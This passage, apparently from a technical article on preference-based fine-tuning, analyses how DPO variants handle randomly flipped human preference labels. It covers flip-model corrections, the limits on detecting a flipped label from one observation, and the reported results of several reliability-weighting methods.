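At $e=0.2$ and a margin of −3, this lowers the weight from 0.95 to 0.12. Labels that the model strongly contradicts have little influence, as do those it has already fitted. Above $e=0.5$, the factor changes sign and the pair trains the policy towards the response labelled as rejected, so the method can repair pairs that a uniform correction can't.

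The correction then depends on estimating $e$ for each pair, but the labels determine only $q$. Replacing $e$ with $1-e$ and $p$ with $1-p$ leaves $q$ unchanged, so each combination that fits $q$ has a counterpart that fits equally well. Xu and colleagues prove that the policy is consistent if the flip model is accurate, and that the flip model converges quickly if the policy's preference probabilities are accurate, so each theorem assumes the accuracy that the other is meant to establish.

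In practice, two restrictions break the tie. The flip model is a logistic regression on a few features, so it can't fit each pair separately. The policy also trains for a while before the flip model does, so that it starts near the solution that treats most labels as correct. Xu and colleagues found this warm-up essential. On HH_Golden with 20% flips, accuracy was 97–99% with it and 77–85% without it.

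The restricted flip model was unusually helpful in the experiment because the injected flips followed a similar rule, which real annotators' errors may not. The method also can't represent a preference for the longer response. If the longer response is preferred in 65% of labels on equally good pairs, any flip rate below one half leaves the spurious margin at 0.62 or enlarges it.

### What one label can reveal

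Luo and colleagues' reliability-weighted DPO uses the policy to identify suspicious labels instead of modeling what causes flips. Any such method has a limit, however accurate the policy is.

Suppose someone knows the true gap $D$ exactly, sees one label, and has to say whether it was flipped. Let flipped and honest labels be equally likely beforehand. The only evidence is whether the label favours the better response, so the best rule is to call it honest if it does and flipped if it doesn't. The rule fails in two cases: an honest annotator chose the worse response, or an annotator chose the worse response and a flip turned the label back to the better one. Both have the probability of an honest minority choice, so the error is

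$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|D|}}$$

where $e$ is the base of the natural logarithm, not the flip rate. For a gap of 1 the error is 27%, and for a gap of 2 it is 12%. No method can do better from one label.

Flipped labels are usually rarer than unflipped ones, which makes it harder to identify any particular label as flipped. The table gives the probability that a label favouring the worse response was flipped, when 20% of labels are flipped at random.

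| True gap | Chance that a label for the worse response was flipped |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 4 | 93% |

When a fifth of labels are flipped, a label favoring the lower-reward response is more likely flipped than honest only if the reward gap exceeds 1.39, which is also the ceiling on DPO's margin at this flip rate. Below that gap, every label is more likely honest than flipped, so reversing suspicious labels would turn more honest minority votes into errors than it would repair.

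A real policy has to estimate the gap as well. On UltraFeedback, reliability-weighted DPO lowered the weight of about 30% of the flipped labels and 11 to 13% of the others. A weight of 0.5 ignores a label and a weight of 0 reverses it, but with Luo and colleagues' settings for that dataset, no weight can fall below 0.54, so the method can reduce the influence of suspect labels but never reverse them. The weights learned by Qu and colleagues' method became less informative as flips increased. On TL;DR with 20% flips, the average weight was 0.72 for correct labels and 0.33 for flipped ones, but on HH-RLHF with 40% flips the averages were 0.52 and 0.50.

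A method can achieve a high win rate without detecting flipped labels well. After two epochs, reliability-weighted DPO averaged a 54.1% win rate against clean-label DPO over the three flip rates, and the PLC-DPO method of Cho and colleagues averaged 54.0%, even though PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance. (Luo and colleagues recomputed these corrections from the final policy, which may have memorised some flips by then, so PLC-DPO could have detected flips better during training.) Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were injected, with win rates of 52.8% and 53.8%. Their advantage without injected flips was larger after one epoch, when their win rates were 48.8% and 48.5%, compared with 37.8% for DPO. Much of their benefit must therefore come from something other than finding the injected flips, such as handling the dataset's own errors and ties, or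 moving the policy further.

More labels from other annotators would help estimate the gap, but the limit holds even when the gap is known exactly. Asking the same annotator again could do more, because someone who sincerely prefers the minority response will tend to choose it again, while someone who misclicked will seldom repeat the mistake. A second label would help less with annotators whose judgements vary from day to day, and it would not reveal a lasting preference for long responses, which would produce the same label both times.
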